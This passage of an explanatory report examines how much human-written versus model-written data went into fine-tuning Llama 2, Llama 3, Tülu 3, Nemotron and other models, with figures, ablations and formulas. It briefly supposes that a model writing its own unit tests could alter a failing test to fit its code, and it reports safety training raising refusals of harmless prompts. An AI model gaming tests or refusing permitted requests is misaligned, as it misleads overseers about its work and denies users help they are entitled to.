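In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) directly tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons. They fixed the total number of training examples, at sizes from 100 to 20,000, and made 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent of them demonstrations and the rest comparisons. They tested these splits on summarization, helpfulness, following precise instructions and grade-school mathematics. After SFT, they trained the models on the comparisons with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model to favor the preferred answers without a separate reward model.

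With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, putting more of the budget into comparisons worked better. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. But using no demonstrations at all hurt results, especially in mathematics, where the pretrained model often gave an answer without showing any working. Using less than a tenth of the budget for demonstrations taught it to reason in steps and improved results on tests such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 15 to 20 percent.

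This result supports Meta's general approach of collecting some demonstrations first and then mostly comparisons (demonstrations made up about 2 percent of the examples its labelers produced). It does not show that 27,540 was the right place to stop, because the largest budget in the experiment, counting both kinds of data, was smaller than Meta's demonstration set. Raghavendra and colleagues also used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, trained them for one task at a time and worked with a fixed set of comparisons, whereas Meta kept collecting new comparisons on its latest model's answers.

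In their main results, Raghavendra and colleagues also assume that a demonstration costs as much as a comparison. For human work, they cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, so the assumption may be close for simple tasks. The gap is probably much wider for long answers by specialists.

Scialom remained convinced, later saying that he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences, according to an Interconnects post copied on the site Personal Learnings. Those preferences could come from models as well as people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) notes that in academic studies comparisons made by models perform about as well as human ones, although leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

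### Three claims that often get merged

Readers have drawn at least three conclusions from Meta's experience with SFT. Each could be true while the others are false, and testing each one requires a different experiment.

| Claim | What Meta reports | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A few good demonstrations are better than many poor ones | Results improved when vendors' demonstrations replaced third-party data | Vary quality and number separately |
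| Tens of thousands of demonstrations are enough | The team was satisfied with the result at 27,540 | Train on 5,000, 15,000, 27,540 and 55,000 from the same labelers |
| People's answers are no better than the model's | The model was "often competitive" on 180 examples | Train one model on each kind of answer to the same prompts and compare the two |

Meta's decision to set aside millions of examples is evidence that quality matters, but the two datasets also differed in other ways. The new demonstrations were closer to the conversations Meta wanted its model to have, and labelers wrote them to Meta's own guidelines. Touvron and colleagues cite LIMA, the experiment with 1,000 curated examples, as a similar finding. Even if quality made the difference, 100,000 good demonstrations might still be better than 27,540.

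Touvron and colleagues say that tens of thousands of demonstrations were enough for a model that then went through several rounds of training based on more than a million comparisons. A set large enough to start that process may still be too small to make a good assistant by itself. In the final evaluation, raters preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat to ChatGPT on 36 percent of prompts and called 31.5 percent ties, but this result reflects the whole training procedure, not just SFT.

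The check of 180 examples has probably been overgeneralized the most. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) cites Llama 2 for the general claim that synthetic SFT data is competitive with human-written data. But Meta's check compared answers side by side, not models trained on them, and a model can learn different things from two answers that look equally good. An answer the model wrote is already likely under its own probabilities, so training on it may change little unless a reward model selected it from several. A labeler's answer of the same quality may contain a fact or an approach that the model would rarely have produced.

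### Small sets for single behaviors

The number of demonstrations a model needs also depends on what it is supposed to learn. To teach Llama 2-Chat about time, the team collected 1,000 SFT examples related to specific dates, with questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president. Each example included the date of the event and the date of the question, since the right answer changes from year to year.

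Touvron and colleagues tested the model by hand on dozens of questions and found that it consistently organized its knowledge by date. They suggest that it had already learned a sense of time in pretraining, even though the text was not in chronological order. If so, the 1,000 examples mainly taught it to use what it knew. The team reports no score and no result for a smaller set, so 100 examples might have been enough. It is also unclear who wrote the answers and whether these examples are included in the 27,540.

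Touvron and colleagues also show a case in which Llama 2 planned a series of calls to external tools, even though labelers had never demonstrated tool use.

Even after training on the demonstrations, early versions of Llama 2-Chat tended to forget an instruction given at the start of a conversation, such as to play a particular character. In Meta's test, the model could refer to such details 100 percent of the time at the second turn, 10 percent at the fourth and never at the sixth. To fix this, Meta built an SFT set from instructions about hobbies, languages and public figures, and had the model write the answers instead of asking labelers for more. After that training, the model was still at 100 percent after 20 turns.

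For safety, Meta collected "only a few thousand supervised demonstrations" before it switched entirely to comparisons and reinforcement learning. It has not published the exact number. Labelers wrote prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer, then wrote the safe answer the model should have given. These demonstrations went into the general SFT set, so they are presumably part of the 27,540, and 3,000 of them would be about 11 percent. The model quickly learned to explain why a topic was sensitive and to offer other help, so the team thought the model had little more to learn from written examples.

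The team then tested how the amount of safety data affects the model, which is the closest the paper comes to the missing curve for demonstrations. They trained six versions, each on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness samples plus between 0 and 100 percent of about 100,000 safety samples. Labelers had written far too few demonstrations to fill these sets, so most of the answers must have come from elsewhere, presumably from the model. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the helpfulness score stayed about the same. In one published example, the model kept writing offensive jokes for a comedy roast until the team used half of the safety data, or about 50,000 samples.

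More safety data also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. These refusals stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 percent with all the safety data, but were much more common on 210 prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack," a candy. An additional example can therefore make a model better on one kind of prompt and worse on another, and an average score may not show either change.

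## Replacing the written answer but keeping the human prompt: Llama 3

Meta released its first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and a larger group that July, Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters. It had already moved Llama 2's labelers from writing answers to comparing them. For Llama 3, models wrote nearly all the SFT answers from the first round on. People still wrote prompts for everyday conversation and judged the answers.

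*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes the method. It covers the models released that July, which it calls simply Llama 3.

### One prompt through one round

In one published prompt, the model is a cheerful meal planner for a family of two adults, three teenagers and two preschoolers. It must use up leftovers, keep weekday meals quick and write a grocery list once the family approves the plan. Annotators, Meta's word for labelers, wrote instructions like these and then chatted with the model to see whether it kept following them.

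At each turn of a conversation, two different models answer. The annotator chooses the better answer and rates the difference on a four-step scale, from marginally to significantly better. If the chosen answer has a flaw, the annotator can correct the text or tell the model what to fix. This gives three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

The team trains a reward model on these rankings, leaving out pairs in which the answers were close. It then samples between 10 and 30 new answers to the annotator's prompt, usually from the best model of the previous round. As in Llama 2's rejection sampling, the answer that the reward model scores highest becomes the SFT target. Because the target is a new answer rather than the one the annotator chose, it's possible that nobody ever reads it.

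Next, the team fine-tunes the pretrained model on these targets and other data, for 8,500 to 9,000 steps for the largest models. After SFT, it applies direct preference optimization on the newest comparisons. The loss at this stage includes a small term for imitating the preferred answer, so the model imitates some human writing if an annotator edited that answer. Finally, the team averages the parameters of several trained versions. Annotators then start work with the improved models, and the cycle runs for six rounds in all. As the model improves, the team asks for more complex prompts in areas where the model is still weak.

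The prompts in the comparison data averaged 45 tokens and the answers 284, so an annotator who writes only the prompt types about a seventh as much as one who writes a full demonstration of the same length. However, the annotator also has to read two answers.

The first round needed a different source, because a newly pretrained model can't hold a conversation for annotators to judge. Scialom told Latent Space that Meta could have paid for new demonstrations, as it had for Llama 2, but instead had the final version of Llama 2 answer the prompts. He expected people to write worse answers than Llama 2, based on his experience on that project, and didn't describe a new test. Llama 2's labelers presumably had some influence on Llama 3 through those answers.

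The Llama 3 team, like the Llama 2 team, published no comparison of models trained on human-written and model-written answers. Llama 3's good results show that model-written answers were adequate, but not that human-written ones would have been worse, especially since Meta also pretrained Llama 3 on about eight times as much text as Llama 2.

### Percentages without a total

The Llama Team names three main sources of SFT data: annotators' prompts with rejection-sampled answers, synthetic data for particular skills, and "small amounts of human-curated data." The last phrase is vague because someone can curate an answer without writing it. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) attributes "the vast majority" of SFT examples to synthetic generation.

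In Llama 3's "helpfulness" mix, which leaves out safety data, general English makes up 52.7 percent of the examples, reasoning and tools 21.2 percent, code 14.9 percent, exam-like questions 8.1 percent, other languages 3.0 percent and long documents 0.1 percent. The final answers average 310 tokens, about seven times the average in InstructGPT's data. The team gives neither the total number of examples nor the share that people wrote.

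It is tempting to work out the total from the code data. The team generated over 2.7 million synthetic code examples for SFT, and if those made up exactly the 14.9 percent, the whole mix would have

$$
\frac{2.7\ \text{million}}{0.149} \approx 18\ \text{million examples.}
$$

But the final mix repeats some sources several times and uses only part of others, and the code share presumably also includes rejection-sampled answers, so the real total could be well above or below 18 million.

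### How the human role varied by domain

Averages for the whole mix don't show the large differences between skills. The table's last column uses the five grades of human involvement introduced earlier.

| Domain | What people contributed | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|
| General English | Prompts, comparisons and some edits | Choosing between answers; for SFT targets, writing only the prompt |
| Code | Prompts for part of the data; automatic checks for the rest | Writing only the prompt or the checking rule |
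| Mathematics | Some problems, and known final answers | Writing only the prompt or the checking rule |
| Other languages | Prompts, a few annotated examples and text reused from other tasks | Mostly writing only the prompt |
| Long documents | The source documents and the generation procedure | Below all five, or at most the checking rule |
| Tool use | Comparisons and edits of single messages | Choosing and editing |
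| Safety | Prompts, written responses and edits | Writing the answer |
| Images and video | Conversations, questions and answers, some based on model drafts | Writing and editing |

### Why the largest model couldn't teach itself to code

Early versions of Llama 3 wrote code with syntax errors, had trouble following instructions and were poor at fixing bugs. The team thought intensive human annotation could in theory solve these problems, but turned to synthetic data because it cost less, was easier to scale and did not depend on how well annotators could program.

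The 8B and 70B models, named for their billions of parameters, improved significantly when the team trained them on data from a larger, more capable model. The team had no such model for the 405B, and training it on its own answers did not improve it and sometimes made it worse. These findings come from initial experiments, and the team gives no scores.

The SFT loss suggests why. Let $p$ be the probabilities with which the current model writes answers to a prompt, and $q$ those of the model in training. If the team samples answers from $p$ and trains on all of them, the expected loss is

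$$
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[-\log q(y\mid x)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)
$$

The first term, the entropy of $p$, measures how varied the model's answers are, and training $q$ cannot change it. The second measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero only when they are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the new model is an exact copy of the old one. Because the sample is finite, the new model also learns chance patterns in it, which could explain why results got worse. For the 8B model, by contrast, $p$ comes from a model that is better at programming, so copying it is an improvement.

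To improve on the old model, the team has to keep some answers and reject others, and the choice has to depend on whether the answers are right. Suppose a share $s$ of the answers is correct, and a check passes correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. The share of correct answers among those that pass is

$$
s' = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a+(1-s)\,b}
$$

If 60 percent of the answers are correct, and the check passes 90 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones, the training set will be 87 percent correct. If the check passes correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the set will still be 60 percent correct, however many answers are thrown out. A useful check has to use information that the model did not or could not use when it wrote the answer.

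For coding, the Llama 3 team got that information by running the code. They showed the model random snippets of code and asked it to invent programming problems inspired by them. Llama 3 wrote solutions, and the team checked each one with a parser and a linter, a program that looks for common faults. The model then wrote unit tests, and the system ran them on the solution. When something failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. The team kept only the dialogues that passed every check, about a million in total. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first, and the model corrected them after feedback.

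This check has limits because the same model wrote the solutions and the tests. If it misread a problem, the tests could easily contain the same mistake. The model could also change a failing test to fit its code. Running a program reliably reveals crashes, but it doesn't show that the program does what the user wanted. The team accepts that it couldn't ensure complete correctness.

Scialom drew a similar distinction on Latent Space. He agreed that rewriting pretraining text with a model is data augmentation, which presents the same material in new forms. By contrast, a calculator, a search engine or code execution can add information that the model's parameters lack. If the model predicts one result and the calculator returns another, the developer has a new training example. He was describing a direction for future models, but the argument also applies to Llama 3's coding data.

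The outside information can also come from existing text. For about 1.2 million more dialogues, the team took code from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 produce, for example, an explanation of it. The model then tried to rebuild the code from the explanation alone. Llama 3 also judged the result, but by comparing it with the original code, and the team kept the highest-scoring examples. The team also translated programs from common languages such as Python into less common ones such as PHP, and checked the results by parsing, compiling and running them.

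Rejection sampling for everyday prompts fits the same pattern, with annotators' comparisons as the source of the outside information.

An informative check can also make the training data worse. Rejection-sampled code often can't run on its own, so earlier versions of Llama 3 gave each answer one point for correctness and one for style, and the team kept only answers with both points. Benchmark scores fell at first, mainly because the filter had removed too many of the hard prompts. The team recovered the loss by revising answers to the hardest prompts until they passed. The filtered set presumably had better answers on average, but it covered fewer of the problems the model most needed to learn.

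### Mathematics and the shortage of prompts

The Llama Team had trouble finding enough hard mathematics problems and worked solutions to them. It turned mathematical text from the pretraining data into questions and answers. It also drew up a taxonomy of mathematical skills, found the skills where the model did badly, and asked people to write problems for those skills.

Llama 3 generated the worked solutions. The team sampled several for each problem and kept those whose final answer was correct. A solution can reach the right answer through wrong steps, so the team also trained reward models to judge the reasoning, including single steps. In its work on images, the team noticed that such faulty explanations were more common when only a small fraction of the sampled answers to a question were correct, and it dropped those questions. If only two answers out of 30 are correct, for example,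 both may be lucky guesses.

The check is therefore least reliable on the hardest questions, where a good worked solution would teach the model the most. A mathematician's solution could be valuable there even if the model does as well as people on ordinary problems, but the Llama Team did not test this.

### Other languages

The data for languages other than English was 2.4 percent human annotations, 44.2 percent material from other language-processing tasks, 18.8 percent rejection-sampled answers and 34.6 percent translated reasoning problems.

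The human-annotated 2.4 percent came from linguists and native speakers and consisted mostly of open-ended prompts. It's unclear how many of the answers they wrote. If this breakdown applies to the 3.0 percent of the SFT mix that the team labels multilingual, the human annotations make up about 0.07 percent of the mix. Even that small share of 18 million examples would be about 13,000, as many as InstructGPT had altogether.

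The 44.2 percent also contains a good deal of human writing. The team took exam questions and texts that exist in more than one language and rewrote them as conversations. People wrote these texts for other purposes, so they don't count as human demonstrations.

During rejection sampling in these languages, raising the temperature (a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random) made answers more inventive, but they sometimes switched languages midway. Before the reward model selected an answer, a separate step checked that the answers matched the prompt's language and script. For example, a Hindi prompt typed in Latin letters should not get a reply in Devanagari.

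The team mostly avoided machine translation, because translated text can sound unnatural and carry over the cultural assumptions of English. It made an exception for its synthetic mathematics problems, whose language is simple, and reports strong gains on a multilingual mathematics test. Translation doesn't change the mathematics in a problem, but a translated conversation about a wedding or a tax return may be wrong for the country where people speak the language. A native speaker's example would be harder to replace there.

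### Long documents

Llama 3 can take in about 128,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a novel. When the team fine-tuned it only on short examples, it lost much of its ability to work with long documents. Meta relied mostly on synthetic long examples instead of asking people to write them, because reading such documents is slow and tedious.

The method produced each training answer in an easier way than the new model would have to, so the model could learn from its predecessor without needing a better writer. An earlier Llama 3 wrote a question and answer about an 8,000-token passage of a long document, and in training the new model had to answer the question from the whole document. For summaries, the earlier model summarized one passage at a time and then summarized the summaries. For code, the team removed an important file from a project and asked which other files depended on it,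 which a program had already worked out from the import statements.

The team found that making this data 0.1 percent of the examples in the mix gave the best balance between short and long tasks. These examples average 38,136 tokens each, so they account for about 5 percent of all the tokens in the helpfulness mix, though only about 0.3 percent of the tokens in final answers. Nobody had to write those answers, so the result is weak evidence of how many human-written ones the model would have needed.

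### Tool use, where choosing was not enough

Llama 3 can call a search engine, run Python code and use Wolfram Alpha, a service for mathematical and factual queries. For these skills, the team relied more directly on people. Annotators judged each message separately, including tool calls and the model's reasoning about their results. They chose between two versions or, if both had major problems, edited one. The conversation then continued from the message they approved, so later steps did not build on an earlier mistake.

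The team began with synthetic examples so that annotators would have less to edit. Annotators started with single tool calls, then moved to conversations, and finally to tasks with several steps. The team did not use rejection sampling here because it saw no gain on its tool-use tests, but it does not explain this result or report the scores.

Selection can only find answers the model already produces, which is likely a problem when good answers are rare. If the model writes a good answer with probability $g$, and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ samples is good is $1-(1-g)^K$. With 30 samples, that chance is 96 percent if one answer in ten is good, but only 3 percent if one in a thousand is. The reward model must then also score a good answer highest. When a task is too hard for the model, a person who corrects its answer provides a good example that selection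 would almost never find.

Scialom gave much the same reason for editing. He told Latent Space that when both answers to a programming problem are very bad, Meta has the annotator correct the better one. This can get the model out of a "local minimum" where its own samples would keep it. He regarded editing as a compromise between demonstrations and comparisons. One such edit is probably worth more than another demonstration of something the model can already do.

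### Safety and images, where people kept writing

Safety data is the clearest exception to the substitution. The team mainly used human-generated data from its vendors, and it told annotators to "meticulously craft" responses according to Meta's guidelines. Meta's model card for the 70B model also describes using both human-generated data from vendors and synthetic data. Models generated additional hostile prompts and rewrote older responses in a better tone, and people edited some of the rewrites.

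Meta's safety policy reflects its own decisions, so general knowledge isn't enough to determine exactly when Meta wants a model to refuse. That may be why people still wrote these answers, though the Llama Team doesn't give this reason. The team found errors and inconsistencies in the vendors' data, especially where the policy was subtle, and built AI-assisted tools to check annotators' work. It concluded from its experiments that quality mattered more than quantity, but published no figures for the comparison.

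The 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70B model to reach similar safety. The team also added harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, to stop the model from refusing too much. English examples did not transfer easily to other languages, so the team collected safety data for each language. A refusal written in Thai might therefore have been worth more than another in English, even if the English set was far from complete.

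Annotators also wrote training examples for Llama 3's image and video versions, which Meta had not released when the paper appeared. They wrote conversations about images, sometimes by editing a model's draft, and questions and answers about videos. Meta kept the language model's parameters fixed when it fine-tuned the image version, so these examples did not affect the text models.

### Ten million, 25 million and "almost" none

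Meta has published two counts for Llama 3's fine-tuning data that seem to contradict each other. Both model cards list public instruction datasets. The card for the April models (Meta, 2024) also lists "over 10M human-annotated examples." The July card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, instead lists "over 25M synthetically generated examples" and gives no count of human-annotated ones. Taken literally, this would mean that Meta replaced 10 million human examples with 25 million synthetic ones in three months.

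That is very unlikely. Llama 2's card used the same phrase for data that was almost all comparisons, and the April card probably does too, though it never defines "annotated." The team also counts each turn of a conversation as a separate example. At the July average of 3.8 turns, ten million examples could come from about 2.6 million conversations. The new card doesn't mention human comparisons, but that doesn't mean Meta had stopped collecting them, since the team still described large-scale comparisons in July.

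The 25 million figure is no easier to interpret, because the card doesn't specify whether the models trained on all of these examples or Meta discarded some. It's also unclear whether the figure includes rejection-sampled answers, which the Llama Team usually lists separately from synthetic data. So subtracting or dividing the two cards' counts won't give the human-written share.

The introduction to Scialom's Latent Space episode quotes him as saying that Llama 3's post-training has no human-written answers, "basically." In the transcript he adds "almost," and he is explaining how the team used Llama 2's answers to get started. The remark fits the paper's account of that first step but is too strong for post-training as a whole, because annotators wrote safety responses and edited other answers. He was also speaking loosely, since in the same reply he put Llama 2's demonstrations at about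 10,000, when the published number is 27,540.

The accounts agree that models wrote most of the SFT answers, that people made a very large number of judgments, and that some human writing remained. They don't say how many human demonstrations there were, and outsiders have no dataset in which to count them. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open models are, lists no available information on Llama 3.1's instruction-tuning data. That is a little harsh given how much the Llama Team explains about its methods, but it is fair in that outsiders can't check the counts.

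In *A recipe for frontier model post-training* (Interconnects), Lambert groups Meta's approach with Apple's and Nvidia's, which also combined synthetic data, repeated rounds, heavy filtering and human preference labels. Scialom said that Meta still didn't know how much annotation was enough, only that the benefits had not leveled off. The Llama 3 recipe dates from 2024, and Meta had already begun training Llama 4 that June, so Llama 3's percentages don't show how much people wrote for Meta's later models.

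## The human-written share in open recipes, from Tülu 3 to the reasoning models

Unlike Meta, some developers have published enough of their SFT data for outsiders to try counting the human-written answers. In November 2024 the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Tülu 3, a family of assistants built on Llama 3.1's pretrained models, along with the training data and code. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) lists the size of each of the 19 datasets in the SFT mix, which total 939,344 prompts, each with an answer.

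### How much of Tülu 3 did people write?

Three of the sets fit the strict definition of a human demonstration. Expert annotators produced the 9,500 examples in No Robots, which cover a broad range of open-ended requests. Volunteers wrote the conversations in OpenAssistant, and Ai2 used 7,132 of the 88,838 examples available. Ai2's researchers also wrote answers to 24 "hardcoded" prompts themselves and repeated them until they had 240 examples. Together these make

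$$
\frac{9{,}500+7{,}132+240}{939{,}344}=\frac{16{,}872}{939{,}344}\approx 1.8\%
$$

Without the repeats, Tülu 3 has 16,656 human demonstrations, about 30 percent more than the 12,725 in InstructGPT's training set. They are a tiny share of Tülu 3's data because Ai2 added more than 900,000 other examples.

Aya's 100,000 examples are harder to classify because contributors to this multilingual collection wrote some answers from scratch and corrected others. Counting all of them as human-written brings the total to 116,872, or 12.4 percent of the mix. Excluding the corrected answers would put the share between 1.8 and 12.4 percent.

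FLAN v2, a later version of the FLAN collection that OpenAI compared with InstructGPT's demonstrations, contributes another 89,982 examples. Including them would raise the share to 22 percent. People wrote many of the answers, but as labels and solutions for research datasets, not as replies for an assistant to imitate. Llama 3's reused exam questions don't count as human demonstrations for the same reason, so 22 percent is too high under this report's definition. It would be a fair estimate of how much of the answer text came from people at all.

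FLAN makes up 9.6 percent of Tülu 3's training examples, but its share of the training loss is probably much smaller. The loss gives every answer token the same weight, and many FLAN answers are probably only a few words long.

The researchers had to work around a software problem to get this weighting. Developers often split a batch into parts that fit in memory, and a widely used library averaged the loss within each part before averaging the parts. If one part holds a 10-token answer and the other a 500-token answer, with the same average loss per token, the short answer makes up half of the total loss when it should make up 2 percent. Lambert and colleagues switched to summing the loss over tokens, which generally worked better on their early data mixes. Two teams could therefore give the same human demonstrations very different weights in training without knowing it.

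### Which answers did a model write?

The 1.8 percent figure assumes that Ai2 kept the original answers in No Robots and OpenAssistant. Its rule was to "generally" keep an answer if a person or a leading model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o had written it. The team removed empty answers and those containing information about models or their developers. If a prompt had no answer, or only one from a weaker model, GPT-4o wrote a new one. Lambert and colleagues don't list exceptions for each dataset when they explain the rule, so a model may have written a few of the 16,872 answers.

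"Keeping the original answer" often meant keeping one written by a model. In the 100,000 conversations from WildChat, real users wrote the prompts and GPT-4 wrote the answers.

Models also wrote the prompts for about 285,000 examples, or 30 percent of the mix. Models tend to repeat themselves when they invent thousands of problems, so Ai2 drew on about 250,000 short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, and asked GPT-4o for a problem to suit each one. GPT-4o then solved the mathematics problems, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the Python programs.

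To teach Tülu 3 to follow exact instructions, such as "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs," the researchers wrote 33 sample instructions by hand. GPT-4o turned them into 29,980 examples, roughly 900 for each instruction. The count of human demonstrations excludes the 33 because they are prompts, not answers.

### What removing data did to the scores

After settling on the final mix, Lambert and colleagues ran ablations, training the 8-billion-parameter model again several times and leaving out one kind of data each time. The average score covers 12 tests.

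| Data removed | Average score | Test with the largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | |
| WildChat | 58.9 | AlpacaEval 2, on open-ended requests: 12.4 to 7.5 |
| Persona-based examples | 58.6 | IFEval, on exact instructions: 72.8 to 53.6 |
| Mathematics | 58.2 | GSM8K, on grade-school problems: 76.2 to 64.1 |
| Safety | 58.0 | Safety average: 93.1 to 74.7 |

These losses are larger than chance differences between runs. When the team trained the same model with five random seeds, the averages ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1. But each loss was mostly in the skill the missing data covered. Without the safety data, the model's safety score dropped by 18 points and most other scores barely moved.

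The results are more mixed than the published summary suggests. For example, the researchers report that GSM8K scores fell without the persona-based data, but their table shows a slight rise, from 76.2 to 76.8. Scores on MATH, a harder test, did fall, from 31.5 to 30.1. The roughly 220,000 persona-based mathematics examples may have added little to what the model learned from the other mathematics data.

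None of these ablations removed only No Robots or OpenAssistant, so they don't show what the human demonstrations were worth. One more run without those demonstrations might not have shown it either. Removing 100,000 WildChat examples lowered the score by 1.2 points. If each human demonstration were worth as much as a WildChat example, removing all 16,632 in the two sets would lower it by about 0.2 points, which is within the range of the five seeds. To detect an effect that small, Ai2 would have needed many runs, or a test of whatever people write better than GPT-4.

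The team also trained on smaller samples of the mix that kept each dataset's share the same. The average score kept rising up to the full 939,344 examples, with a large gain on GSM8K, but TruthfulQA scores fell. The researchers stopped at that size because they had set other prompts aside for preference training. Since larger samples contained more human-written and more model-written answers, the rise could have come entirely from the model-written ones.

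How much a set of examples helps also depends on how the model was pretrained. Ai2 trained several pretrained models on the same mix. Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, which is of similar size, scored 49.4. That 18-point gap is more than twice the 8 points Llama lost when Ai2 removed the mathematics data.

Most of the model's improvement at pleasing users also came after SFT. The 8-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.4 after SFT to 33.5 after direct preference optimization. The comparisons used in that stage were largely synthetic, so the improvement required few human judgments and no new human-written answers.

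### Tülu 3's data against SmolTalk

SmolTalk is a mix of about 1.1 million examples made for SmolLM2, a family of small models. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared it with Tülu 3's mix by training the same pretrained models on each with the same settings. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on 14 tests rose from 41.7 before SFT to 50.3 with Tülu 3's mix and 51.4 with SmolTalk. The 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2's average rose from 31.1 to 35.2 and 35.5, respectively.

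The Tülu 3 and SmolTalk data mixes performed similarly overall, but Tülu 3's was better for programming. Llama solved 58.5 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, after training on Tülu 3's mix and 54.5 percent after training on SmolTalk.

Djuhera and colleagues describe much of SmolTalk as model-generated. Its largest named components include conversations whose prompts a model invented, and sets that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated for summarizing, rewriting and following constraints. Comparing SmolTalk with Tülu 3 can't show whether Tülu 3's human demonstrations made a difference, because the mixes differ in too many other ways. A model that labeled every example classified 36 percent of Tülu 3's data as mathematics, compared with 23 percent of SmolTalk's. About 95 percent of Tülu 3's examples have a single turn, while 70 percent of SmolTalk's have several. Djuhera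 and colleagues also did not separate human answers from model answers in either mix.

Djuhera and colleagues tested whether a smaller, better set could match the Tülu 3 and SmolTalk mixes. They took about 100,000 examples from each and kept roughly 80,000 in all, choosing those where the labeling model gave the prompt its highest marks and the answer high marks. The selection generally gave Llama better results than the 100,000 examples from Tülu 3, but not better than those from SmolTalk. Compared with the Tülu 3 sample, though, it did more than 2 points worse on following exact instructions and much worse on programming. Meta had a similar problem when it filtered code for Llama 3 and lost too many hard prompts. Djuhera and colleagues then also took the type of task into account. Their final mix has 14 percent fewer examples than Tülu 3's and 27 percent fewer than SmolTalk, and they report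 that it matches or beats both on important tests.

If a seventh of the examples can be removed without hurting performance, those examples added little to the rest. However, the labels used for the selection may be unreliable. The labeling model classified 95 percent of Tülu 3's data as English, although the multilingual Aya dataset makes up 10.6 percent of the mix.

### Nemotron and Ling: what "human-annotated" leaves open

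NVIDIA had reported a similarly small human share in June 2024. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* describes a 340-billion-parameter assistant that NVIDIA post-trained using about 20,000 human-annotated examples. Models generated more than 98 percent of the data for SFT and preference training.

NVIDIA's other figures roughly agree with that percentage. SFT used about 800,000 programming examples, then 200,000 examples of general tasks. The largest set of preference data had 300,000 examples. These add up to 1.3 million, and the 20,000 human-annotated examples equal about 1.5 percent of that total.

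Only 10,000 of the 20,000 human-annotated examples were for SFT, which is 1 percent of the million SFT examples, or 5 percent of the general stage if NVIDIA put them all there. It's unclear whether people wrote these 10,000 answers, chose them or corrected them, because NVIDIA says only that they are human-annotated. The 20,000 also seems to leave out some human work, since NVIDIA added public datasets for science questions, financial reports and tables, and describes one of its sources for questions about documents as human-annotated.

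The other 10,000 examples, a set called HelpSteer2, were people's ratings of answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA trained a reward model to predict these ratings. On pairs of answers where the better one is hard to identify, the reward model was right 87 percent of the time. A language model that NVIDIA simply asked to choose was right 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. NVIDIA then used the reward model to discard weak dialogues and to rank most of the answers in its preference data. The 10,000 ratings therefore affected a large part of the synthetic data, a far wider influence than 10,000 written answers could have had through SFT alone.

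NVIDIA also reports that a model can outperform its teacher. Its first synthetic data came from Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a much smaller assistant from the French company Mistral. An early version of the 340B model, trained on that data, did better than Mixtral and became the teacher for the next round. The gain may have come from something other than imitation, since the student started from a stronger pretrained model, the reward model had filtered the data, and preference training followed SFT. NVIDIA doesn't report a run that separates these causes, so the result doesn't refute the argument from Llama 2 that imitation can't take a model beyond those it imitates.

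The technology company Ant Group discloses less about its Ling models. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a starting set of one to two million SFT examples "derived from a combination of human annotations and open-source resources." Models then expanded the set "by a substantial factor." Ant Group doesn't say how many of the starting examples people wrote, and the "open-source resources" may well include answers by other models. The starting set is up to 150 times as large as InstructGPT's, but we can't tell whether it contains more human demonstrations.

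Ant Group found that much of its synthetic data, especially the code, followed similar patterns. Removing the most similar 10 to 20 percent of examples didn't harm the model's main abilities. In a separate experiment on preference data, results got slightly worse when the team added new answers to prompts it had already used. In both cases the extra data repeated something already in the set. A human demonstration on a familiar topic could be just as redundant, though Ant Group didn't test that.

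### Reasoning without demonstrations

All of these recipes begin with SFT. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so its post-training used no human demonstrations.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model has to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. DeepSeek used verifiable rewards for correct answers and the right format, and nobody wrote or judged the reasoning.

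For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the algorithm compares each one with the rest of the group. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}
$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, the others score 0, and all have the right format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, every reward is equal and training has no answer to reinforce. The method can therefore start only if the pretrained model already sometimes solves some of the problems.

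On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this.

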